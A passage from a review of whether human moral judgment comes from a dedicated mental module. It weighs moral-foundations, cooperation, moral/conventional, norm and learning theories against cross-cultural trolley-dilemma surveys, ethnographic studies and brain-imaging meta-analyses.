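Haidt and Joseph chose their foundations by looking for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world and already have an evolutionary explanation. This method does not determine how many foundations there are. In 2007 the theory's supporters offered $1,000 to anyone who could establish another foundation or show that one of the five should be dropped. Nobody won the full prize, but three entrants received $500 each for strong candidates.

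The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry tries instead to derive the list from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He identifies seven types of situation in which people do better by cooperating, each with its own part of morality: helping relatives (family duties), working together towards a common goal (group loyalty), trading favours (reciprocity), showing strength in a contest (bravery), giving way in a contest (deference), dividing a disputed good (fairness) and respecting prior possession (property).

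Deference is the least obvious of these, but it can count as cooperation. Suppose two men want a fishing spot worth 10 to either of them, and the loser of a fight would suffer an injury as bad as losing 30. If they are evenly matched and both fight, each has an equal chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, for an average loss of 10. If one gives way, he gets nothing and the other gets 10, so both do better than they would by fighting. A group whose members know when to yield will therefore lose less to injuries. Curry expects that evolution and culture have produced solutions to each such problem, and that people regard those solutions as morally good.

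His main evidence is a survey of ethnographic records from 60 societies, which supports the claim that people widely approve of these kinds of behaviour. The list may not cover all of morality, though. Some people condemn acts that nobody else will ever know about, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag in private, and it is hard to see what problem of cooperation such an act creates. Even a complete list would belong only at the highest of Marr's levels, because the seven problems could be solved by seven modules or by one flexible learner.

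### Moral and conventional rules

Dwyer's argument about hitting and pyjamas relied on the work of the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who in the 1970s began to study how children separate moral rules from conventions. His teacher Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that for children under about six, "wrong" meant little more than "likely to be punished". Turiel took the main features of his test for moral judgment from philosophy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts. R. M. Hare had argued that moral judgments must apply to everyone in similar circumstances, and Alan Gewirth had argued that nobody can escape a moral duty by appealing to an institution's practices.

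In the test, a child hears about a girl who pushes another child off a swing. The experimenter asks whether this was wrong, how serious it was, and why. The experimenter also asks whether it would be all right if the teacher said there was no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong at a school in another country. Turiel counts the judgment as moral if the child thinks the push would be wrong whatever the teacher said and wherever it happened, and he expects the child to justify it by mentioning harm, injustice or someone's rights. He counts the judgment as conventional if the child thinks the teacher could permit the push and that other schools might do things differently.

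By their fourth birthday, most children responded differently to hitting or stealing than to chewing gum in class, so Kohlberg was wrong to think that young children treat all rules alike. Researchers have published more than 60 papers in this tradition, and found the same pattern in Korean children, Ijo children in Nigeria, Amish teenagers and children with autism, but not in psychopaths.

Turiel's moral domain is not a module in Fodor's sense. He thinks children construct it by reflecting on what they see, such as one child hitting another, who then cries, and this requires no innate or encapsulated system. Turiel's group never specified a mechanism, so Kelly and Stich's *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (2008) supplies one for them, with two mental stores. One holds rules about harm, justice and rights, along with the information that these rules apply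 everywhere and do not depend on authority. The other holds the remaining rules, along with the information that people in charge may change them.

If the mind works this way, a child's answers should fall into two groups, moral and conventional, and the content of the rule should determine which group she gives. Kelly and Stich argue that neither prediction is true. In a 1993 study by Haidt and colleagues, poorer participants in Brazil and the United States heard about people who privately cleaned a toilet with the national flag or masturbated with a dead chicken. Many accepted that nobody was harmed, but still called the acts seriously wrong, everywhere and whatever the rules said. In Arab villages in Israel, Mordecai Nisan (1987) found that children gave most of the answers in the moral group even when asked about calling a teacher by his first name.

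People also treat some harmful acts as wrong only in certain times or places. In 2007 Kelly, Stich and colleagues asked people about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Far more accepted the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was common and legal, than if it happened today. A defender of Turiel can reply that people who accept the historical whipping don't think it was unjust, so it never fell under the moral rules. But the theory then depends mainly on injustice to identify moral rules, and its defenders must explain how the mind recognises injustice without relying on the judgment that the act is wrong.

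The test also presupposes an answer to what makes a judgment moral, as opposed to legal or aesthetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decades of work on that question produced nothing close to agreement. When a village child says it would be wrong anywhere to use a teacher's first name, we could conclude that she has moral views about etiquette, or that Turiel's questions don't identify moral judgments. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* surveys work that has led many researchers to conclude that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment and does not come from a specific cognitive process.

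### A general psychology of norms

Kelly and Stich prefer a theory that Stich developed with Chandra Sripada in 2006, in which two innate mechanisms handle norms. The acquisition mechanism detects when people punish or condemn some behaviour, infers the rule behind their reactions and passes it to the execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the rule, detects violations of it, and makes the person want to obey it and to punish those who don't. These desires do not depend on any expected benefit. For example, a traveller may leave a tip at a roadside café she will never visit again, and feel indignant at a companion who leaves nothing.

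Several facts about norms fit this design. Every known society has norms, and most children know some by age three to five. Children acquire the norms of the group that raises them, whatever their ancestry, and many cultural differences are present by age nine. The design also explains why people may treat rules about food, burial or clothing as binding whatever the authorities say, since any rule can enter the store.

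That flexibility makes the theory easier to reconcile with awkward findings and harder to refute. Kelly and Stich expect answers to Turiel's questions to occur in almost any combination, so they must also explain why so many children in so many places give the same combination of answers about hitting. Perhaps adults everywhere punish hitting in ways that mark it as a norm, and enforce rules about gum differently. But Dwyer argued that parents often correct both in the same tone.

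The role of emotion is also uncertain. Stich (2008) thinks emotion helps to motivate punishment, but finds less evidence that it motivates obedience. A hypnosis experiment influenced him to place moral judgment after emotion in his diagram of the system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who had learned under hypnosis to feel queasy at a harmless word judged characters more harshly when the word appeared in the story. Landy and Goodwin's findings about disgust are a reason not to rely much on this result.

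Sripada and Stich propose an innate, specialised module for norms in general, which handles norms about food and funerals as well as norms about murder. Their theory counts as a denial of moral modules because this module isn't specific to morality, but someone who regards all of these norms as moral could call it a moral module. Part of the dispute is therefore about how broadly to use the word "moral".

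### Emotion, inference and learning

Prinz, who explains moral judgments by the sentiments children learn, does not posit even a norm module. He regards morality as a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, so he expects much more moral variation than nativists do. His best evidence is the variety of moral codes. But anger and disgust are common outside morality. A cyclist may be furious at a puncture without thinking that the nail did anything wrong. Without reintroducing a specialised mechanism, Prinz has to explain what makes some angry reactions moral. He answers that moral judgments involve both anger at others and guilt at oneself. This excludes the cyclist's anger, but makes it hard to say that a person who never feels guilt makes any moral judgments.

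In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, the philosopher Joshua May agrees that there is no moral module but argues that moral judgment comes mainly from inference. This inference uses general capacities to work out an action's consequences, the agent's intentions and the rules that apply. It may be fast and unconscious, as when someone decides from a date's manner that he is trustworthy. In his view, feelings help by drawing attention to what matters, but they do this for every subject, including mathematics and which apples to buy.

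May imagines an android that can learn, read other minds, calculate outcomes and tell whether an act breaks a rule. Even without emotions, he expects, the android would acquire moral judgment if it lived among other social creatures. A follower of Prinz would compare the android to someone blind from birth who says that ripe bananas are yellow, because its moral judgments would depend on the feelings of others.

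May relies most on evidence that moral and non-moral difficulties tend to occur together. Psychopaths lack guilt and compassion, but they also have poor attention, delusions of grandeur and trouble learning from punishment. This fits a shortage of general abilities, but it doesn't rule out a small moral mechanism that depends on those abilities and fails when they do. Hauser and colleagues could accept all of May's account of intentions and consequences and still hold that specifically moral principles combine them. Sripada and Stich would say that a dedicated mechanism supplies the knowledge of rules that May's account requires.

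Other researchers explain moral judgment by how people and animals learn what is worth doing. Fiery Cushman, who had worked with Hauser on the trolley experiments, proposed in 2013 that they learn this through two processes. In one, they attach value directly to an action according to how it has turned out before, so a child who has burnt her hand avoids the stove even when it is off. In the other, they predict the likely outcomes of each option and compare them. In the footbridge case, comparing outcomes favours pushing someone, but it feels wrong because pushing people has turned out badly before, which is not true of flipping a switch.

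An earlier experiment by Cushman and colleagues supports the idea of a value attached to the action itself. They asked people to perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a disabled handgun at an experimenter. Participants knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else perform the same acts or made similar nonviolent movements themselves.

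The psychologist Molly Crockett uses the same kind of model for choices that involve other people's pain. In a 2014 study, she and her colleagues offered people extra money in return for extra electric shocks, either to themselves or to a stranger. They described the value of accepting an offer as

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the person minds the shocks. She should accept when ΔV is above zero, which happens when the payment per shock is more than κ/(1 − κ). With κ at 0.5 she wants more than one unit of money per shock, and with κ at 0.75 she wants more than three. On average, κ was higher for the stranger's shocks than for people's own. One equation therefore covers a selfish trade and a moral one, with only the weight changed.

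Learning of this kind has to start from something the learner already finds good or bad. If babies are born disliking other people's distress, learning builds on something very like the care foundation. Giving something a low value also differs from judging it wrong. A diner who has had two terrible meals at a restaurant gives it a low value and stays away, but she doesn't think that everyone has a duty to avoid it or that those who go deserve blame. A theory of value learning can explain why someone is reluctant to do something much more easily than why they believe nobody may do it.

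Not all the theorists have said what their views predict about other cultures, brain activity and brain damage, so some entries in this table are inferred from the mechanisms they propose. A patient who lost only the ability to make moral judgments would be hardest to explain on the last three views.

| View | Other cultures | Brain activity | Brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal moral grammar | The same principles everywhere, with exceptions that vary within limits | Some activity specific to moral judgment and common to all moral topics, though perhaps not in one place | Some injuries impair moral judgment and spare general reasoning and theory of mind |
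| Moral foundations | The same few concerns everywhere, with different emphases and triggers | Different patterns for different concerns, but no single spot for each | An injury could weaken judgments about purity, for example, and spare those about care |
| Morality as cooperation | People approve of all seven kinds of cooperation but rank them differently | Different patterns for the seven kinds, if each has its own mechanism | Selective losses by kind of cooperation, on the same condition |
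| Moral and conventional domains | Children everywhere separate harm and injustice from convention | Moral and conventional violations differ even when people find them equally serious | An injury could remove the distinction and spare knowledge of the rules |
| Norm psychology | Norms everywhere, with very varied content | Similar activity for any norm a person has internalised, whether about violence or food | People lose the motivation to follow and enforce norms of every kind |
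| Emotion and culture | Wide variation that follows upbringing | Activity in general emotional systems | Loss of emotion impairs moral judgment along with other emotional responses |
| General inference | Agreement where people share beliefs about consequences, intentions and rules | The same systems as in non-moral reasoning about those things | Moral difficulties come with non-moral ones |
| Value learning | Variation that follows what people have seen rewarded and punished | Overlap with the valuation of money, food and pain | Moral and non-moral learning suffer together |

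## Does agreement across cultures show a shared moral module?

If people are born with a moral grammar, a villager in Papua and a student in Boston should draw some of the same moral distinctions despite their different upbringings. Researchers have looked for such agreement using online dilemmas, laboratory experiments and old ethnographies. They have found a good deal of it, but they have also found disagreement where we would least expect it if moral grammar were innate.

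### Trolley cases in many countries

The verdicts on Denise, Frank, Ned and Oscar came from the Moral Sense Test, a website that drew visitors from 120 countries in 2003 and 2004. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, broke the answers down by nationality, religion, ethnicity, age, education and sex. They report that in all 36 groups large enough to test, more people judged it permissible for Denise to turn the train than for Frank to push the man. The effect size (w) was 0.78 for Denise versus Frank, which is large by the usual threshold of 0.5, but only 0.17 for Ned versus Oscar.

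This result comes mostly from Americans. Of the 2,646 people in the comparison of Denise and Frank, 2,218 were from the United States, 31 from Brazil and 24 from India. Everyone answered in English. For Ned and Oscar, there were too few people outside the United States to compare countries. The study is therefore good evidence that age, sex, religion and schooling make little difference among English-speaking internet users, most of them American, but rather weak evidence about people in general.

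Readers may also wonder whether to trust Hauser's data, because the US Office of Research Integrity found in 2012 that he had committed misconduct in federally funded monkey experiments. Its findings did not cover the Moral Sense Test.

Others have since repeated the main result on a much larger scale. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. Visitors to a website saw drawings of the switch case, the footbridge case and a loop case like Ned's, and chose what a man in blue should do. In every country, people endorsed sacrificing the one man most often in the switch case (81 per cent on average), less often in the loop case (72 per cent) and least often in the footbridge case (51 per cent). Smaller surveys had left the order of the switch and loop cases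 uncertain. In a project covering 19 countries, the difference between those two cases was statistically significant in only 11, and in two countries it was slightly reversed.

This sample was skewed too. Of the about 20,000 visitors who filled in an optional survey, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were younger than 32, and 73 per cent had been to college. A young engineer in Seoul may have more in common with a young engineer in São Paulo than with a South Korean farmer.

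In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled test in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. They studied the effect of personal force, meaning that the agent uses his own strength against the victim. People rated how acceptable the killing was from 1 to 9. Personal force lowered the rating by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern, which are small to medium effects (Cohen's d between 0.29 and 0.51). A second set of stories, about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea, gave the same result in all three clusters.

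In their second experiment, Bago and colleagues tested a 2009 finding by Joshua Greene and colleagues that Americans object to personal force much more when the victim's death is a means of saving the others. They clearly replicated this in the West, but the evidence was weaker elsewhere. In the East, the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real effect than no effect, was 0.6, so the data hardly favoured either. In the South it was 9.4, just under the threshold of 10 they had set in advance.

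They had wanted 1,800 people in each cluster but got 323 in the East and 690 in the South. Their exclusion rules had removed 80.6 per cent of the 27,502 participants, most often because they already knew dilemmas of this kind. When they included everyone, the effect also appeared in the East for the trolley dilemma, but not for the speedboat dilemma. The second experiment therefore leaves open whether Eastern participants judge differently or were too few for the effect to be detected.

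*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) compared English and Chinese participants. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less willing than the English to flip the switch. Replacing the deaths in some stories with injuries that would heal made no difference in either country. Moral grammar predicts this, because its rules forbid battery as well as homicide. But the injuries replaced deaths on both tracks, so the choice was still five against one, and someone who only compared the totals would also have given the same answer for injuries as for deaths.

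### Cooperation in 60 societies

Ethnographic records cover many people who will never answer an online questionnaire. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms from 603 ethnographic works about 60 societies from every major region of the world. They searched each paragraph for signs that people approved or disapproved of the seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. Of the 962 signs they found, 961 showed approval. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, where a man could be admired for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of the owner. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

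The figure of 99.9 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Coders had instructions to count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it is hard to use either phrase without implying approval. Two of the three coders also wrote the study. The third did not know the hypothesis, but read only the 1,426 paragraphs the other two had selected. On fairness, the coders at first agreed little more than they would have by chance, because the third had counted sharing in general while the other two counted only the division of something in dispute.

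The records also have gaps. The researchers found evidence of an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and we can't tell whether the others were absent or just unrecorded. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion and morality in 15 cultures, lists missing information and unrepresentative samples of cultures among the standard faults of research on coded ethnographies. Still, these faults would not easily hide a society that despised courage or thought it wicked to help one's relatives. The survey is fairly strong evidence that such societies are rare or nonexistent, but much weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values.

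In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 196 more societies by using a computer to count words associated with each value. They again found most of the values in most of the societies. A word count can show that ethnographers mention courage or theft when describing a society's ethics, but it is a poor guide to what the people there thought about either.

### Where moral judgments differ

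Intention is central to Mikhail's rules, and some of the largest cultural differences concern it. In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and a large group of colleagues told people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, stories about wrongs such as battery, theft and the poisoning of a well. The stories differed in whether the character had acted on purpose and whether he had an excuse. People in every society gave these facts some weight, but how much varied greatly between societies and between kinds of wrong. In some societies, people judged a deliberate wrong hardly worse than an accidental one.

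*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, which reviews this work, also describes a study by McNamara and colleagues that suggests a possible explanation. The indigenous iTaukei people of Yasawa Island in Fiji, who have a norm of treating other people's minds as opaque, judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians or North Americans did. But when the experimenters first drew attention to what the character was thinking, the iTaukei changed their judgments more than the other groups did. They seem able to weigh intentions but don't do so by default. A defender of moral grammar could say that the groups differ in performance but not in competence, and in this case, unusually, could identify what interferes with performance. A critic could answer that if culture determines whether people consult intentions at all, the innate part of the theory is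 now quite small.

Linda Abarbanell and Hauser tested two of the principles from the trolley research in 2010, with Maya villagers in Mexico who speak Tseltal. Like people in industrial societies, the villagers judged a harm worse when it was a means than when it was a side effect. Unlike people in those societies, they did not judge harm by action worse than harm by omission, even though they thought actions contributed more to causing a harm. The researchers checked that the villagers had understood the stories and could use the scale. Maya from a less rural and better educated group did judge harm by action worse.

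The result is a problem for any theory that says both principles are innate, but it also contains some of the best evidence nativists have. The principle that held up in a farming village, the distinction between means and side effects, is the harder of the two for a child to learn from scolding.

Some agreement across cultures counts against Turiel's theory that people treat moral wrongs as wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested this in five small-scale and two large-scale societies. People tended to condemn an act less if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it. This pattern was widespread, but it is close to the reverse of what Turiel would predict.

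The largest study of moral differences is the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, in which Awad and colleagues collected roughly 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. People around the world tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Grouping countries by the strength of these preferences produced three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster.

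Small-scale societies don't all differ from industrial ones in the same direction, either. People in the remote Yalimo valley of Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save several, according to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among small-scale farmers in Nicaragua.

### Why the order can be universal while the rates vary

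Because the three trolley cases ranked in the same order of acceptability in all 42 countries, Awad and colleagues propose that basic cognitive processes explain the order, while culture affects how many people accept each sacrifice. Jiang and Harvey object that this work offers no evidence for the claim about cognitive processes. It helps to work out how much a theory would have to assume to predict the order.

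In the loop case, unlike the switch case, the man's death is a means of saving the others, and the footbridge case adds personal force. If people count each of these features against an act at all, they must rank the switch case as most acceptable, then the loop, then the footbridge. People in one country might care a lot about personal force and only a little about means, and people in another might do the reverse, but both groups would produce the same order.

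The rates depend on how much each feature counts and on how willing people are to sacrifice anyone. Suppose this willingness follows a bell curve within each country, and a person accepts a sacrifice if her willingness is above a threshold that varies by case. We can set the three thresholds to match the average rates of 81, 72 and 51 per cent. In a country with the same thresholds, where people are on average half a standard deviation less willing, the rates would be about 65, 53 and 32 per cent. Most people there would reject the footbridge sacrifice, which a bare majority accepts elsewhere, even though everyone ranks the cases in the same way.

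In this example, the gap between loop and footbridge is 21 points in both countries. In the real data, Awad and colleagues found that this gap varied between countries, even among those with large samples, whereas the smaller gap between switch and loop became more uniform as samples grew. So culture probably affects how much weight people give to pushing someone, as well as their general willingness to sacrifice one person to save others.

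They proposed relational mobility, the ease with which people in a society can replace their friends and partners, as a cultural cause. Across the 23 countries with data, people in countries with higher mobility were more accepting of sacrifice, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch case, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. They argue that people distrust those who would sacrifice one person for several, at least in the Western countries where psychologists have tested this, so someone who can't easily find new friends has more to lose by holding such an opinion. Jiang and Harvey think their Chinese participants were likewise more influenced by what others would think.

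The more familiar explanation, that collectivist cultures discourage sacrifice, has less support. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* discusses collectivism as a possible reason Russian and Western judgments differ, and Russians in that study did endorse sacrifice less. But a larger comparison of Russians with Americans did not find this difference, and Bago and colleagues found no strong link between a country's collectivism and its respondents' answers.

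Rates can also change within a culture. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues found that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen steadily over recent decades, to between about 45 and 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Genes don't change that fast, so something people learn must affect the rates. Differences between studies need more caution because the questions can differ. The Moral Sense Test asked whether Frank's push was permissible, and only 11 per cent of people said it was, while the later website asked what the man should do.

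The common order is evidence that people in all these countries share something that makes harm as a means and personal force count against an act, though the differences in rates suggest that culture affects how much these factors count. A moral grammar with adjustable weights would produce both findings, but so would several theories without a moral module.

### From agreement to a module

Agreement across cultures supports a shared moral module only if it would be surprising without one. People everywhere carry water in vessels with closed bottoms, and nobody explains this by a module, because anyone can notice that water runs out of vessels with open bottoms. Moral agreement could also arise without a shared module, in at least five ways.

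| Other explanation | How it produces agreement | What would favour it | What would favour an innate module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar social problems | Groups everywhere must share food, end quarrels and protect children, and they arrive at similar rules | A value is missing where its problem doesn't arise | Children develop the value even there |
| Similar experience | Pushing people leads to tears and punishment almost everywhere | Judgments differ where children see and hear different things | Children draw the distinction without relevant experience, or against it |
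| Cultural contact | Trade, missions, courts and films spread the same rules | Connected societies agree more than isolated ones | Isolated societies agree just as much |
| Shared understanding of action | Everyone can tell causes from conditions and means from side effects | The same distinctions shape judgments that have nothing to do with morality | The distinctions matter only to moral judgment |
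| Biased samples | Volunteers resemble one another in schooling and internet use | Agreement weakens among people without either | Agreement persists among them |

Curry's findings don't favour a module over the first explanation, because his theory allows for cultural as well as evolved solutions, and a society could reach a cultural solution by trial, error and argument. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) connects rigid rules with a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. If rigid rules have such advantages, they could arise through learning as well as evolution.

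Researchers could test whether the agreement comes from a shared module or from shared social problems by studying societies that lack one of those problems. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 70 of 84 cultures had private property. If children in the other 14 still objected when someone took what another child was using, even though adults there thought such taking unimportant, that would be some evidence for a module.

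Similar experience could explain a lot of the trolley results. Cushman's value learning, for example, would produce agreement about Frank, since pushing people presumably turns out badly in most places. Researchers could test this kind of explanation with the Tseltal villagers. If Nichols and colleagues are right that children pick up the difference between doing and allowing harm from the rebukes they hear, Tseltal parents should scold children for failing to help much more often than American parents do. If both groups scold for doing harm and for failing to help in the same proportions, the children must be getting the difference from somewhere else.

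Cultural contact is hard to rule out as a cause of the agreement. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, because two societies that took a rule from the same missionaries count as only one piece of evidence. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, but the average publication date of their sources was 1961, by which time many of the societies had long dealt with traders, churches and colonial courts. The problem is worse for the websites, since everyone who used them was online. Similarly, language models may agree because their training data overlaps. Each participant from a village with little schooling therefore provides more evidence than an additional website user, and agreement about intentions and omissions is weaker in these villages.

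The fourth explanation is the most damaging to the inference, because it would work even if the agreement is real and innate. Cushman and Liane Young argued in 2011 that the distinctions in the trolley research come from outside moral psychology. People think an action causes an outcome more than an omission does, and that an agent intends a means more than a side effect. These judgments then affect how wrong the act seems. If so, people everywhere could agree about Ned and Oscar because they all understand plans the same way.

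But understanding the action can't be the whole explanation. The Tseltal villagers saw the causal difference between acting and failing to act, as other people do, but it didn't affect their moral judgment. Something else must make a causal difference matter morally, and in this case it appears to vary with upbringing. The distinction between means and side effects has affected moral judgment in every population where researchers have tested enough people. That could be because the effect is innate, or because no society tested so far teaches its children otherwise.

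## What does brain imaging show about where and how moral judgments are made?

Brain imaging seems to be more direct evidence of what happens in people's heads than agreement across cultures. If people have a localised moral module, some part of the brain should be active when they judge right and wrong, but not during other equally difficult tasks. Researchers have been looking for such a region since about 2000. They now agree fairly well about which regions are active during moral judgment, but disagree about what the activity means.

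### Two processes in the trolley cases

Joshua Greene and colleagues published the most influential of the early experiments in 2001. They scanned people considering three kinds of dilemma: "personal" (such as pushing a man off a footbridge), "impersonal" (such as switching a trolley to another track) and non-moral (such as whether to take a bus or a train). The vmPFC, which researchers link to emotion, was more active for the personal dilemmas (Young and Dungan, *Where in the brain is morality?*, 2012).

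Greene explained the difference with a dual-process theory. Imagining the push causes a fast emotional reaction against it, while slower, deliberate reasoning favours the option that saves more lives. The theory assigns the reasoning to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, which is also active when people hold numbers in mind or resist a habit. The emotional reaction usually outweighs the reasoning in Frank's case but is too weak to do so in Denise's.

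In 2004 the same group tested harder dilemmas. In one, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and its parent can save everyone else only by smothering it. The dlPFC was more active during difficult dilemmas like this one than during easy ones, and also when people approved of a sacrifice rather than rejecting it. In a later experiment without a scanner, a distracting task slowed people's approvals of such sacrifices but not their refusals. This is better evidence than the scans that approval takes deliberate effort, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about what the dlPFC does.

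Another early argument for the theory failed. In the 2001 data, people who approved of personal harms had taken longer to answer, suggesting that they first had to overcome an emotion. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues showed in 2009 that this pattern came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone had quickly rejected the harm.

Critics also object that Greene's theory assumes two competing modules, one for emotion and one for reasoning. The theory doesn't require either process to be specifically moral, since people also use emotion and reasoning to choose a holiday. If it is right, the trolley verdicts come from general abilities, which counts against a moral faculty. But the theory requires the two processes to be fairly separate, which is doubtful because nobody is horrified by the push without understanding what it will do to the man, and the number of lives saved matters only to someone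 who cares whether people live.

Greene's own later work also makes the division less clean. In 2014 he and Amitai Shenhav asked 35 people which option in a dilemma felt worse, which would do more good, and which was more acceptable overall. The vmPFC was more active for the overall judgment than for either of the others. So the region that had seemed to supply the emotional response may instead help to combine emotion and calculation. This leaves a weaker version of the theory, in which both influence a general system for weighing options.

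### The search for a uniquely moral region

Greene compared moral dilemmas with one another, but many early researchers compared moral material with non-moral material, hoping to find the moral part of the brain. Young and Dungan argue that these experiments mostly detected responses to the emotional and social content of the moral material. In one study, people read statements such as "We break the law when necessary" and "Stones are made of water". The first statement is about morality, but it also brings to mind people, their motives and the trouble they might get into. The regions that were more active for moral material included the vmPFC, the amygdala (a small structure deep in the brain that responds to threats and other emotional events) and the TPJ. Researchers already associated all of these regions with emotion or with understanding other people.

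After that, many researchers stopped trying to remove emotion and theory of mind from their experiments and began to study how each contributes to moral judgment. Suppose a woman stirs poison into a friend's coffee, believing it is sugar. Young and Saxe found that people with more activity in the right TPJ judged accidents like this more leniently, presumably because they gave more weight to what the woman believed. But the right TPJ also responds when people read about beliefs with no moral importance.

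Some neuroscientists doubt that the right TPJ is specialised even for theory of mind, because nearby tissue responds to many kinds of unexpected events. To test this, Young and colleagues gave people stories about expected and unexpected events, some mental and some physical. The right TPJ responded more to the mental events, and it made no difference whether they were unexpected. This is fairly good evidence that the region is specialised for thinking about minds, but Young and Dungan knew of no comparable evidence for any region specialised for morality.

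They also say that such a region would have to be active only for moral judgments, and for all of them, including those about disloyalty and impurity as well as harm. This standard is right for a single, localised moral faculty, but it is too strict for moral modules in general, which could be narrower or more spread out.

Young and Dungan allow that there may be a moral faculty that takes in information about causes, intentions and harm from general systems and combines it into a verdict, much as Hauser and colleagues propose. But they point out that combining this information may not require a separate faculty. People combine a glass's height and width to judge how much it holds, and nobody thinks they have a faculty for volume. They suggest that the concept of harm may be the most promising candidate for something specifically moral, because its use outside morality is less obvious. That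 suggestion seems weak to us because the concept is so broad. A gardener thinks about what harms roses, and a doctor about what harms the liver, without judging anybody.

### What fifty articles have in common

Most of these experiments scanned only 10 to 40 people, so any one of them may be misleading. Researchers therefore combine their results, usually with a method called activation likelihood estimation (ALE).

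An imaging study reports peaks, the coordinates at which activity differed most between two tasks. A peak is only roughly accurate, because people's brains differ and samples are small. ALE therefore replaces each peak with a three-dimensional bell curve of probability, which is narrower for studies with more participants. For each voxel, or small block of brain tissue, the software finds the highest probability that any peak from a given experiment assigns to it. An experiment that reports ten peaks close together therefore doesn't count ten times. The software then combines the experiments:

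ALE = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability from the first experiment, and so on. If three experiments give a voxel probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, its score is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99), or about 0.059. This number means little until the software compares it with the scores that would arise if the peaks were scattered at random. Voxels with unusually high scores count as a finding if they form a cluster too large to be a likely result of chance.

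ALE therefore measures whether studies report activation in the same locations, but not how strongly those regions respond. It also cannot correct for a bad comparison. If every experiment compared upsetting moral stories with dull non-moral ones, ALE would reliably identify regions involved in being upset.

*Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied ALE to 50 articles. Twenty-two used dilemmas (713 participants) and 28 used simpler cases (755 participants). A simpler case might be someone killing for money, an act that no moral principle supports.

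| Region | Agreement among studies of simpler cases | Agreement among studies of dilemmas | More consistent for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precuneus (on the inner surface towards the back) | yes | yes | simpler cases, on the right |
| TPJ, both sides | yes | yes | dilemmas |
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC, above the vmPFC) | yes | yes | dilemmas |
| vmPFC | yes | no | simpler cases |
| Orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes) | yes | no | simpler cases |
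| Right temporal pole (at the front of the temporal lobe) | yes | no | simpler cases |
| Anterior cingulate cortex (behind the dmPFC) | yes | no | neither |

The precuneus, TPJ and dmPFC appear in both the map for simpler cases and the map for dilemmas. Fu and colleagues also list the vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex and temporal pole as shared, but that is hard to reconcile with their results. They say their test takes the lower of the two scores at each point, so a region missing from the dilemma map shouldn't pass. The precuneus scored 6.27 for simpler cases and 7.61 for dilemmas, yet its "shared" score is 8.97, higher than either. Their longer list probably comes from an analysis that pooled all the studies, which they also describe. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of judgment share the first three regions.

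The differences between dilemmas and simpler cases are harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues suggest that simpler cases depend more on quick emotional evaluation, while dilemmas depend more on handling conflict and working out what people think. However, 28 of the 30 dilemma comparisons asked what the participant would do, whereas 24 of the 32 simpler-case comparisons asked about someone else's act. The dilemmas were also all unpleasant, while many of the simpler cases were about good deeds. When Fu and colleagues compared dilemmas only with unpleasant simpler cases, no region was activated more consistently for dilemmas. They also tested the differences at a lenient statistical threshold, without the correction for multiple tests that they used for the two main maps.

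The dlPFC, which does the reasoning in Greene's theory, doesn't appear in the dilemma map either. This is only weak evidence against his theory, because most of these studies compared moral dilemmas with non-moral ones. People have to reason about both, so the comparison would remove much of the activity that reasoning causes.

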